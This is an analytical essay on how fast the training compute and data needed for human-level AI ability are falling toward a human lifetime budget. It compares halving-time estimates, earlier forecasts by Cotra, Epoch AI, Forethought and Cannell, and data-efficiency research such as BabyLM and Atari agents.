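*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the best direct evidence about a human-sized budget. It compares models that were once at the frontier with later models trained with about the same compute, and measures how fast the best scores rose. In four neighbouring bands between about 6 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, capability rose by 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale. This is almost exactly the yearly rise behind the paper's main estimate, so it implies the same halving time of 4.6 months.

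This is much faster than the 13 months at 10^18 FLOP. However, the bands overlap, so they share models, and each contains only four to seven models. Across all budgets, the yearly rise ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. The researchers say they have too few frontier models at different scales to test whether progress depends on scale.

The two results also measure different things: one measures pretraining loss on fixed data, and the other measures benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept rising over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explain this more easily than steeper scaling lines do. Kaplan's statement that Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models below 10^26 FLOP also fits that explanation. But some of a later model's improvement may come from distillation from a teacher trained with much more compute.

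Nobody has measured how the gains from post-training vary with scale, but Forethought thinks they probably grow with the size of the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a correct answer, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and several studies report that small models stop improving far below the level that larger ones reach. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, partly because a clean experiment would have to hold all earlier training constant. Epoch AI similarly doubts that reasoning training would have helped a model the size of GPT-2 much. If post-training has a minimum useful scale, it matters a great deal whether that minimum is above or below 10^24 FLOP. Small reasoning models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was trained with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, suggest that it is below, at least for models that can learn from the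 outputs of larger ones.

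## Calculating when the trend reaches the human budget

The wait until a machine can learn within a human lifetime budget, B, is H × log₂(C/B), where H is the time the compute requirement takes to halve and C is the compute that a machine of comparable ability needs with present methods. A reasonable starting value for C is 10^26 FLOP, because by Kaplan's account most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 trained with less. If B is 10^24 FLOP, C is 100 times B and the requirement must halve 6.6 times. If a study reports the factor F by which the requirement falls each year instead of a halving time, the wait in years is log(C/B)/log F. A sixfold yearly fall closes a hundredfold gap in log 100/log 6, or 2.6 years.

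The table repeats the calculation for five rates and for the bottom, middle and top of the range that Carlsmith's estimates imply for B. Waits are in years, calculated with C = 10^26 FLOP.

| Rate of progress | Where the rate comes from | B = 10^22 | B = 10^24 | B = 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months | AlexNet-level image classification | 17.7 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Halving every 13 months | Pretraining with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 14.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
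| Halving every 8 months | Language models up to 2023 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 6× a year | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 10× a year | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Counting from the end of 2026, the middle column gives dates from the end of 2028 to late 2035. The zeros mean that a machine trained with 10^26 FLOP has used no more computation than a person's brain, if the brain performs that much and the machine has learned as much as the person.

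Which input matters most depends on how wide the gap is. The slowest rate in the table makes the wait 4.4 times as long as the fastest does, whatever the gap. A tenfold error in B changes the wait by half when the gap is two orders of magnitude, but by only a twelfth when the gap is twelve orders.

This helps with a dispute about why Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI now looks too late. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says her model had to cross twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Twelve orders take about 22 years at her rate and 12 at the actual one, whereas a hundredfold error in the compute requirement would have moved her date by less than four years. Alexander therefore blames the growth rate. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, counters that estimating the compute requirement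 is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander's argument is stronger for a forecast that starts twelve orders away, but the reply's argument carries more weight for the human budget, which is perhaps two orders away. If C is 10^28 FLOP, as Davidson and Houlden assume, every wait in the middle column doubles.

### Ability has to stay fixed

C is the compute needed to reach one stated level of ability, and it can fall while the largest training runs grow. The growth of those runs, about 4.2 times a year, therefore does not show that machines are moving away from the human budget.

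Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months. A year later, another developer can match that model with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run has grown to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP and produces a much better model, because its effective compute is about 12 times that of the 2026 run.

If a forecaster now replaces C with the size of the newest run, the gap is 420-fold and the wait is 5.8 years, longer than the 4.4 years calculated a year earlier. Repeating the substitution every year would push the date back indefinitely. If C stays tied to the ability of the 2026 model, the remaining wait is 3.4 years, which is correctly one year less than before.

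If both trends hold until the spring of 2031, training a model as good as the 2026 one will take 10^24 FLOP, and the largest run will use nearly 6 × 10^28. The first figure can be compared with human learning, but only if the 2026 model was roughly as capable as a person.

### Which machine counts as a match

AI systems have proved major open theorems, which hardly anyone can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. But in the same release, Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, and two other leading models scored about 21 per cent each. The best available agent still falls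 short of a professional on most of the projects.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring site Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). Human reviewers compare each delivery with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

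The index covers more skills than one person could learn. Each project compares the agent with a specialist in that field, and an architect who also had to animate videos and produce audio would fail most of the 240 projects. So 41.3 per cent is a poor score for a firm of specialists but might be a very good one for an individual. However, the index doesn't test whether an agent can take up an unfamiliar trade and become good at it, as a person can.

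A rise in the score also doesn't imply a fall in training compute. The best result rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. 新智元 reports that the testers had by then added a second agent, which checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. This help uses compute when the model runs, which the training total doesn't include. A forecaster who estimates C from the index therefore has to hold the tools and the running budget constant as well as the score.

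In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average on the regular tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong (2026) tested the successors to those two models and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

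C therefore differs from task to task. For proving theorems, a model that already does the work sets an upper limit on C, and the forecaster can start counting halvings from there. For the working life of a competent professional, no such model exists and C is a guess. Better tools and a little more post-training might be enough to match the professional at 10^26 FLOP, in which case the wait at eight months per halving is 4.4 years. If it takes a hundred times as much training, the wait is 8.9 years.

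### Whether the rate carries over

Every rate in the table measures progress on abilities that machines already had. Cotra doubted in 2020 that such rates would apply to a transformative model, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Image classification has a simple, well-defined score that many researchers can work to improve directly, but they can reduce the compute needed to train a model that does not exist yet only through proxies, such as improving the design of language models.

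She added that a transformative model might need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. If each of the three accounted for a third of the training compute, a tenfold saving on language alone would reduce the total by only 30 per cent. Halving the total would require progress on at least two of the abilities.

Besides the 16-month halving time for AlexNet, Cotra cited commercial software that had halved its solving time on a standard set of planning and scheduling problems every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, with the hardware held fixed. She also used Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Because these problems were all well defined, she assumed slower progress for a transformative model.

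A similar objection appears in the comments on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 forecast posted on LessWrong. One commenter argues that once a task has a solution, researchers work backwards from it, and finding a faster route takes only ordinary ingenuity. In the extreme case, anyone can match AlexNet without training by copying its weights. Another commenter distinguishes doing known things more efficiently from exploring new things more efficiently, and thinks much of the measured progress is in doing known things.

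The post cites a calculation that modern chess software running on a 1994 desktop computer could have played as well as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. This is a reduction in the computation needed for playing, not for training. It also took decades of work on chess programs, so it is weak evidence of how quickly chess programmers of the 1980s were approaching Deep Blue's level.

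Since 2020, algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed in her adjustment. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already made the obvious efficiency gains at AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target, while harder tasks left much more room for improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu had likewise found faster progress at higher accuracies. Measured progress can therefore be faster on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, the opposite of what Cotra expected.

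But the faster rates also come from benchmarks, so her worry about direct optimisation applies to them too. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a pupil to the SAT, the American college entrance test, and note that benchmarks tend to cover whatever is easy to grade. Inflated scores bias a halving time if developers have tuned newer models harder than older ones, because part of the apparent saving in compute then exists only on the test. If old and new scores are inflated to the same degree, the halving time isn't biased. The gap between the leading models' benchmark results and their performance at Epoch AI's office work suggests that the problem is real, but doesn't show how large it is.

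The forecast can be split into when an ability first appears and how long it then takes to reduce the training compute to the human budget. Suppose that in 2029 a developer first trains a machine that matches professionals across most kinds of work, using 10^27 FLOP. Reaching the human budget of 10^24 FLOP then takes ten more halvings. At eight months each, that happens around the end of 2035. At the 16× to 60× a year that MIRI found for catching up with an existing ability, it takes at most two and a half years. But MIRI's figures probably include distilled models, which makes them too optimistic for this purpose. Neither rate helps predict the date of the first match, which depends on spending and on discoveries that halving times don't measure.

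### Four earlier forecasts

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before anyone had measured a halving time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s. All three based their predictions on the number of operations a brain performs each second. From 2020 on, forecasters could also use measurements of algorithmic progress, and four of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

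The 2020 post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* multiplied expected gains from algorithms, budgets and hardware between 2020 and 2030. Extending the 16-month halving time gave a gain of about 160-fold from algorithms, and the post settled on a range of 100- to 1,000-fold. In a later note, the author was "less confident and bullish" about that part. The original range has held up well. Six years at eight months per halving give a 512-fold gain, so algorithms may have reached the middle of the range four years early. At the 16-month AlexNet rate, the gain so far would be only 23-fold.

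The post also includes an early estimate of C from the blogger Gwern, who extrapolated, very roughly, that GPT-3 would need 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as people do. That is about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, or 19.4 halvings above the human budget. At eight months per halving, the compute needed would fall to the human budget in 2033. This is close to the date in the table, but the agreement means little, because the estimate extrapolates a curve across six orders of magnitude and predicting text is only one of the things people learn.

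In her 2020 report, Cotra gave each of her six hypotheses its own halving time and a cap on how far the compute requirement could fall by 2100. She allowed larger reductions for hypotheses with higher starting requirements.

| What the training run resembles | Assumed halving time | Cap on total gains | Time to use up the cap at 8 months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 3.5 years | 100× | 4.4 years |
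| A brain-sized model learning short tasks | 3 years | 100× | 4.4 years |
| A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 years | 1,000× | 6.6 years |
| A brain-sized model learning tasks of medium length | 2 years | 1,000× | 6.6 years |
| A brain-sized model learning long tasks | 2 years | 10,000× | 8.9 years |
| The whole of evolution | 2 years | 100,000× | 11.1 years |

On these assumptions, a machine never learns with as little computation as a child. Cotra's median requirement for the lifetime hypothesis falls only from about 10^28 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^26 in 2100, which is still a hundred times the lifetime budget. By about 2025, however, language models seem to have achieved the full hundredfold reduction she allowed, some 75 years before the end of her forecast. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model,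 and that many readers would want to change these numbers.

In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She wrote that she had originally projected research progress as a simple trend, but that it would probably speed up as companies invested more. She also now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough to count as transformative. A model could do that without learning new skills as efficiently as people do, which she expected to come later. Forecasts of transformative AI and of human learning efficiency can therefore have quite different dates, even when both start from the brain.

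In the Direct Approach (2023), Epoch AI estimated the compute requirement without reference to the brain. It used a scaling law to calculate how much training compute a model would need before an expert judge had to read a text as long as a scientific paper to reliably tell the model's writing from a human's. For algorithmic progress, it started from the measured rate in image classification and made two adjustments, both based on a poll of its staff.

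One is a multiplier for the move from image classification to transformative models. Its median is 0.66, so the staff expected progress to be about a third slower, much as Cotra had. Combined with the starting rate, this gives 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time of about ten months. Ho and colleagues later found that language models had improved slightly faster than image classifiers, but both estimates have wide intervals and neither study covered scientific work.

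The other adjustment is a limit on total gains. If v is the gain that the trend alone would give and L is the limit, the model uses

gain = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

When the trend reaches a tenth of the limit, the formula gives 95 per cent of v. When v equals L, it gives 63 per cent, and after that the gain soon stops growing. Progress in the model therefore looks almost normal until the trend reaches about a tenth of the limit, and a forecaster watching only the trend would get little warning. The median limit is about five orders of magnitude, with an 80 per cent interval from roughly two to twelve. At the median rate, the trend would reach the median limit in the mid-2030s. If the limit were only two orders above the 2023 level, progress would nearly have stopped by now. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

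**Forethought's five orders of magnitude (2025).** Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, makes the comparison with a human lifetime directly. It assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which puts GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the machine would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person at learning. Closing that gap takes 16.6 halvings, or 11 years at eight months each. (The note goes on to argue that software could improve well past the brain's level.)

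Better models have not required training runs as large as Forethought assumed. Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a thousandth of that size, covers some models that advanced the frontier. Using that ceiling as C shrinks the gap from five orders of magnitude to two and the wait to 4.4 years. Three of those five orders came from a guess about the size of a future model, which affected the date more than any plausible change to the brain's side of the calculation would. The remaining two depend on the other half of Forethought's assumption, that an operation in a machine is worth as much as one in a brain. The models of late 2026 have not yet met that condition on freelance work or Epoch AI's office tasks.

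## Learning from as little data as a person does

The waiting times calculated so far cover only computation, but the gap in data is wider. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 100 times the human budget for computation, while large language models are trained on 10,000 to 1,000,000 times as many words as a child encounters.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, according to the Stanford psychologist Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. An earlier script by Frank, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, extends both figures to age 20 and adds 250,000 words of reading a week after age five to the upper one:

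lower bound: 12 × 20 × 100,000 = 24 million words

upper bound: 12 × 20 × 1,000,000 + 52 × 15 × 250,000 = 435 million words

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million words for an average college-age person, which also falls inside this range.

Most developers of the leading models no longer publish how much data they train on, but Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per English word, that is about 11.5 trillion words, or 26,000 times the upper human figure and 480,000 times the lower one. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra put at 100 lifetimes of reading. That is about 530 times the upper human figure for age 20, a larger multiple than Cotra's because few people spend their whole childhood reading.

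A model needs some of the extra data because it learns about a wider range of things than a person does. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that effective data doubles every six and a half months. At that rate, a 26,000-fold gap would close in about eight years, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

Children also seem to get more out of each word as they grow. Frank fitted a model of word learning to parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as t^κ, where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, evidence builds up steadily and doubling the age doubles the odds. The fitted values ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found that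 the models' κ was close to 1.

Frank suggests two kinds of explanation. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and they learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. The study can't separate these explanations, and parents' reports partly reflect how talkative a child has become. But the result makes it less likely that a fixed multiplier on data will close the gap, because such a multiplier moves a model further along its curve without changing the curve's shape.

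### Counting what the senses take in

Words are a small part of the data a child receives. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which gives about 10^15 bytes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, receives 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model, so the model is the more data-efficient learner.

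How much more data the child has received than the model depends on the data rate assumed for the optic nerves. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) a second. At that rate, one eye has delivered less than four times the model's data by age four.

Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), calls the eye's raw bit rate meaningless because most of the signal is predictable. A person sitting in front of a screen for an hour receives billions of bits but hardly any new information. Estimates of a picture's content range from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. At 500 tokens per waking second, a four-year-old has seen about 29 billion tokens and a 20-year-old about 210 billion. The adult total is a seventieth of the tokens Llama 3.1 was trained on, even though it counts every second as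 a new picture.

Counting vision in tokens therefore narrows the gap from more than four orders of magnitude to about two. Gwern points out that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be surprising if bandwidth explained human efficiency. Training on pictures as well as text has not greatly changed how fast models improve with scale.

The senses might matter for other reasons. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists candidate explanations for the gap: what children already know about the world, the link between words and things they can see, and the social, interactive nature of their input. A child who hears "dog" while a dog is in the room gets a clue to the word's meaning that isn't in the word itself, and token counts don't include it.

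### More synapses than seconds

The brain also has an unusual amount of storage for the experience it gets. In a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that people have about 10^14 synapses and live for only about 10^9 seconds, which works out to about 100,000 synapses for each second of experience. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain has far more parameters than data.

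Language models have fewer parameters than training tokens, whereas people have far more synapses than tokens of experience. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.05 parameters per token. Developers who want small models that are cheap to run use about 2,000 tokens per parameter. A person who has encountered 435 million words, or about 570 million tokens, has 175,000 synapses per token, which is 3.5 million times the Chinchilla ratio. If every second of life also supplies 500 tokens of vision, the person has 200 synapses per token, which is 4,000 times the Chinchilla ratio.

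Hinton concluded that people must learn a great deal from perception without being told the right answers, because no other source supplies enough information to set so many synapses. Other writers take the ratio as a sign that the brain is undertrained. Gwern speculates that people can generalise from little data because they have excess parameters, but calls this idea "unlikely".

Ordinary training can't just copy the brain's ratio of parameters to data, because a network with many parameters and little text tends to overfit. It memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Most attempts to train on a child-sized corpus are designed to get round this problem.

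### A corpus of a child's size

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) bases the limit on an estimate that children meet 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million for the Strict track and set 10 million for Strict-Small. The current rules (BabyLM, 2026) also limit training to ten passes over the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a child doesn't hear the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times, and that unlimited repetition favours teams with more compute.

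The models learn grammar well. In 2025 some entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. They were weaker at understanding, and every entry scored below humans on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers also wanted to test models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn this way. Earlier research had found that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

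Progress has been uneven from year to year. No 2025 entry in the Strict track beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning design, but some entries in the Strict-Small track did.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the public Strict-Small leaderboard as of 8 September 2026. The paper's own model, which an AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed, led with 42.25 points, and the best entry from another team had 41.80. The score averages nine measures, including how well a model predicts human reading times, so it isn't a percentage of language mastered. The leading models still did poorly on some individual tests. They scored between 17 and 29 per cent on Entity Tracking, which tests whether a model can work out where things are after a series of moves. On everyday physical reasoning they scored between 36 and 41 per cent,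 where guessing gives 37.5.

These models therefore train on about as many words as a child encounters but are less competent than the child. They may also benefit from more data than their word count suggests, because the 2026 rules let entrants use feedback from a teacher model that was trained on far more text.

### Paying for data with compute

BabyLM's limit on passes rules out the obvious remedy for a shortage of text, which is to use more compute on the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, up to four passes over the same tokens were nearly as good as fresh text, but the gains then fell off quickly. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. As the models grew, their error on the training text kept falling,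 but scores on some tests levelled off or dropped.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, asked how well a developer could train a model with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They measured the gain by how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

Two changes produced most of the gain. One was strong regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each training step, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this, results kept improving as models grew to as much as 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule recommends. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times the text.

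The other change was ensembling, or training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Networks that start from different random weights pick up different patterns in the same text, so the average is better than any one of them. Using an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was equivalent to training on 3.75 times as much text. The figure of 5.17 is the limit Kim and colleagues extrapolated for ever larger and more numerous models, and nobody has trained a model that reaches it.

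Q Labs, a research group, took the approach further with an open challenge to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, again without limiting compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched a standard baseline trained on a billion tokens. Part of the gain came from running some layers of each network several times per token, which adds computation but not parameters. Gülbahar and colleagues reuse layers for the same reason.

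Three months later, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *q0*. They saved many copies of a model over one long training run, trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before it, and combined the copies with learned weights.

| Recipe | Training text | What the recipe trains | Equivalent gain in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, strong regularisation | 200M tokens | one 1.4B-parameter model | 2.09× |
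| Kim and colleagues, ensemble | 200M tokens | five 1.4B-parameter models | 3.75× |
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated limit | 200M tokens | unlimited | 5.17× |
| Slowrun, March 2026 | 100M tokens | ten 1.8B-parameter models | 10× |
| q0, 256 passes | 100M tokens | two runs, 128 saved copies | 12× |
| q0, 960 passes | 100M tokens | five runs, 480 saved copies | 12.9× |

The gains from the two projects aren't directly comparable because they use different baselines. Slowrun's corpus is about 77 million words, well within the range that people encounter by age 20.

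A tenfold gain in data efficiency comes with a much larger loss in compute efficiency. Mandal and colleagues' own baseline, an ensemble of eight models that also reaches about 10×, makes 256 passes over 100 million tokens, or 25.6 billion tokens in total. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP. A model of the same size that read a billion different tokens once would need 1.1 × 10^19, or 26 times less. If a developer sized the model by the Chinchilla rule instead, with 50 million parameters for a billion tokens, training would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about 900 times less. Such a small model might not reach the same loss, so the true multiple probably lies between 26 and 900. The ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to run for each prediction. Distillation can reduce that compute, and Kim and colleagues kept 83 per cent of an ensemble's benefit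 in a model an eighth of its size.

The Chinchilla correction made the opposite trade, so an improvement in one measure may be a step backwards in the other.

Better methods can also improve both at once. The q0 recipe matched the 256-pass ensemble after about 56 passes over the same text, a 4.6-fold saving in passes. The saving in FLOP is probably somewhat smaller, because training each new copy also requires computing its predecessor's predictions.

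A person is efficient with both data and computation, learning from at most a few hundred million words and about 10^24 FLOP by Carlsmith's central estimate. The 960-pass version of q0 stays within both limits. Counting the repeated layers, it used perhaps 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a few hundred times less than a human lifetime. But it is far less capable than a person. It correctly answered 49 per cent of ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions. Most of them offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

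More compute is available, but more passes are unlikely to be the best use of it. Going from 256 to 960 passes raised the equivalent gain only from 12× to 12.9×. A 12.9× gain is equivalent to about 1.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, and Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 11,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that the multiplier would hold with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

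Other methods may add to the total. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the training text lowers the loss further, even when combined with a large ensemble. Time could also become a limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best recipe under unlimited compute can need so many sequential training steps that it can't finish in a practical amount of time, even with more chips.

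### Two hours of Atari

Researchers measured data efficiency in game-playing programs for years before they turned to text. Florian Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) compared how much play different programs needed to reach the same score. The amount halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. It halved every 4 to 9 months for simulated robots that learned from camera images, and every 5 to 24 months for those that received exact positions and speeds.

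Later that year, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. The system played each of 26 games for about two hours and reached a median of 109 per cent of the human score. The human score came from a professional games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours. In 2015, DQN needed about 38 days of play per game to do comparably well, roughly 500 times as much. The amount of play needed therefore halved nine times in under seven years, or once every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's range.

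EfficientZero also used extra compute to learn from less data. It learned a model of each game, used it to simulate dozens of possible continuations before each move, and trained repeatedly on stored experience. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues matched human scores after two hours of play without this kind of look-ahead, using a much larger network and many more training updates per step. EfficientZero V2 raised the median score to about 129 per cent of human level in 2024.

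These results show that a machine can learn a narrow skill from scratch with no more practice than a person needs. In one respect they understate the achievement, because the human tester brought decades of knowledge about ladders, keys, enemies and falling, while an Atari agent starts with none. When Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised such features in a simple video game in 2018, people took more than twenty minutes to finish it, up from about two.

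In other ways, these results overstate data efficiency. Researchers spent years adjusting their algorithms on the same 26 games, and the two-hour figure leaves out all the play that went into those attempts. The average also hides failures, since EfficientZero did worse than or about as well as the human on about half of the games. More importantly, the agent starts each game with a fresh network. After two hours of Pong, it knows nothing that helps with Breakout, another game with a ball and a paddle, whereas a person quickly sees the resemblance. We therefore can't add up two-hour successes to estimate how much data a machine would need to learn thousands of skills over 20 years, using each to learn the next.

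Large language models carry knowledge from one task to another. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same material. For that one skill, the model's data efficiency was close to human, but its ability to learn from a grammar book came from pretraining on far more text than the person had ever read.

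## Whether the brain marks a limit on learning efficiency

The calculations so far assume that the compute needed for human-level ability can fall as far as the human budget of about 10^24 FLOP. People are some evidence that it can, because a computer running the brain's learning algorithm should need about that much, leaving aside whatever a baby inherits. But this doesn't show that the algorithms in use today can become that efficient, or how much less compute a better one could need.

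Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, argues that evolution has already brought the brain close to the practical limit on learning efficiency. Davidson and Houlden think methods could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain's level. Byrnes argues that the brain runs a different kind of learning algorithm from today's networks, so progress on those networks won't necessarily reach the brain's level.

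### Energy per operation and the number of operations

Cannell starts from energy. Sending a bit of information along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy, which he puts at about 10^−19 joules per nanometre for a reliable signal. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, or 10^18 nanometres, carrying around 10 bits a second. Signalling alone therefore needs about

10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^−19 J per bit per nm = 1 watt.

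He estimates that the calculations in the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The whole brain uses about 10 watts by his figures, so it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size. Natural selection would have favored this efficiency because brain tissue uses about ten times as much power as the same amount of other tissue. Some readers disputed the physics of his wiring estimate.

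Even if the estimate is right, it concerns the energy used by each operation, whereas the human budget counts operations. A brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than the task requires. Byrnes gives the example of neural circuits that keep a steady rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop of, say, 30 neurons. Simulating such a circuit takes computation for every neuron and connection, but a programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

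The brain's slowness also restricts which algorithms it can use. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock, so a person who recognises an object in under a second has time for at most about a hundred steps. A chip could run an algorithm that takes many more sequential steps but fewer operations in total. One of Cannell's readers compared the brain to a programmer who has only two clock cycles to calculate a sine and must look it up in an enormous stored table, but who could calculate it without the table if given 200 cycles.

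Cannell accepts that brains are inefficient at evolutionarily recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. His case for efficient circuits relies mostly on vision, which evolution had far longer to improve.

### Cannell's case about learning

Cannell's claims about learning do bear on whether learning requires a minimum number of FLOP. His theoretical argument is that a learner can test only as many candidate explanations of its data as its compute allows, so if good explanations are spread evenly among the candidates, its error falls as a power of compute. Deep networks follow such a law, and Cannell infers that brains do too. He concludes that both already belong to the best possible class of learners.

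But learners in the same class can differ greatly in the compute they use. LSTMs and transformers both follow power laws, yet Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 29 times less compute to reach the harder of their two target losses. A better algorithm could likewise need much less compute than the brain.

Cannell also claims that the compute a brain or machine uses while learning largely predicts what it can do. In 2022 he estimated this compute for 17 systems. His estimates for animal brains were 10^11 operations for a roundworm, 10^17 for a honey bee, 10^19 for a lizard, 2 × 10^21 for a cat and 2 × 10^22 for a raven. For machines, they were 5 × 10^17 for AlexNet and 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. He put the human brain at 10^25, ten times the usual estimate for a lifetime, because he assumed a faster rate of computation. More compute goes with more ability across the list. But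 he also included the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing, so compute sets only an upper limit on ability.

The list spans 14 orders of magnitude, so it is too coarse to locate a floor on compute. EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, a shift of only 1.6 orders of magnitude on Cannell's scale. A relation that holds to within one or two orders of magnitude is compatible with substantial algorithmic progress, including progress past the brain's learning efficiency.

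Cannell's forecast that machines would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032 has done fairly well. By his figures, the largest training runs have already used more than ten times the human brain's compute. The resulting models prove major theorems but fail most freelance projects.

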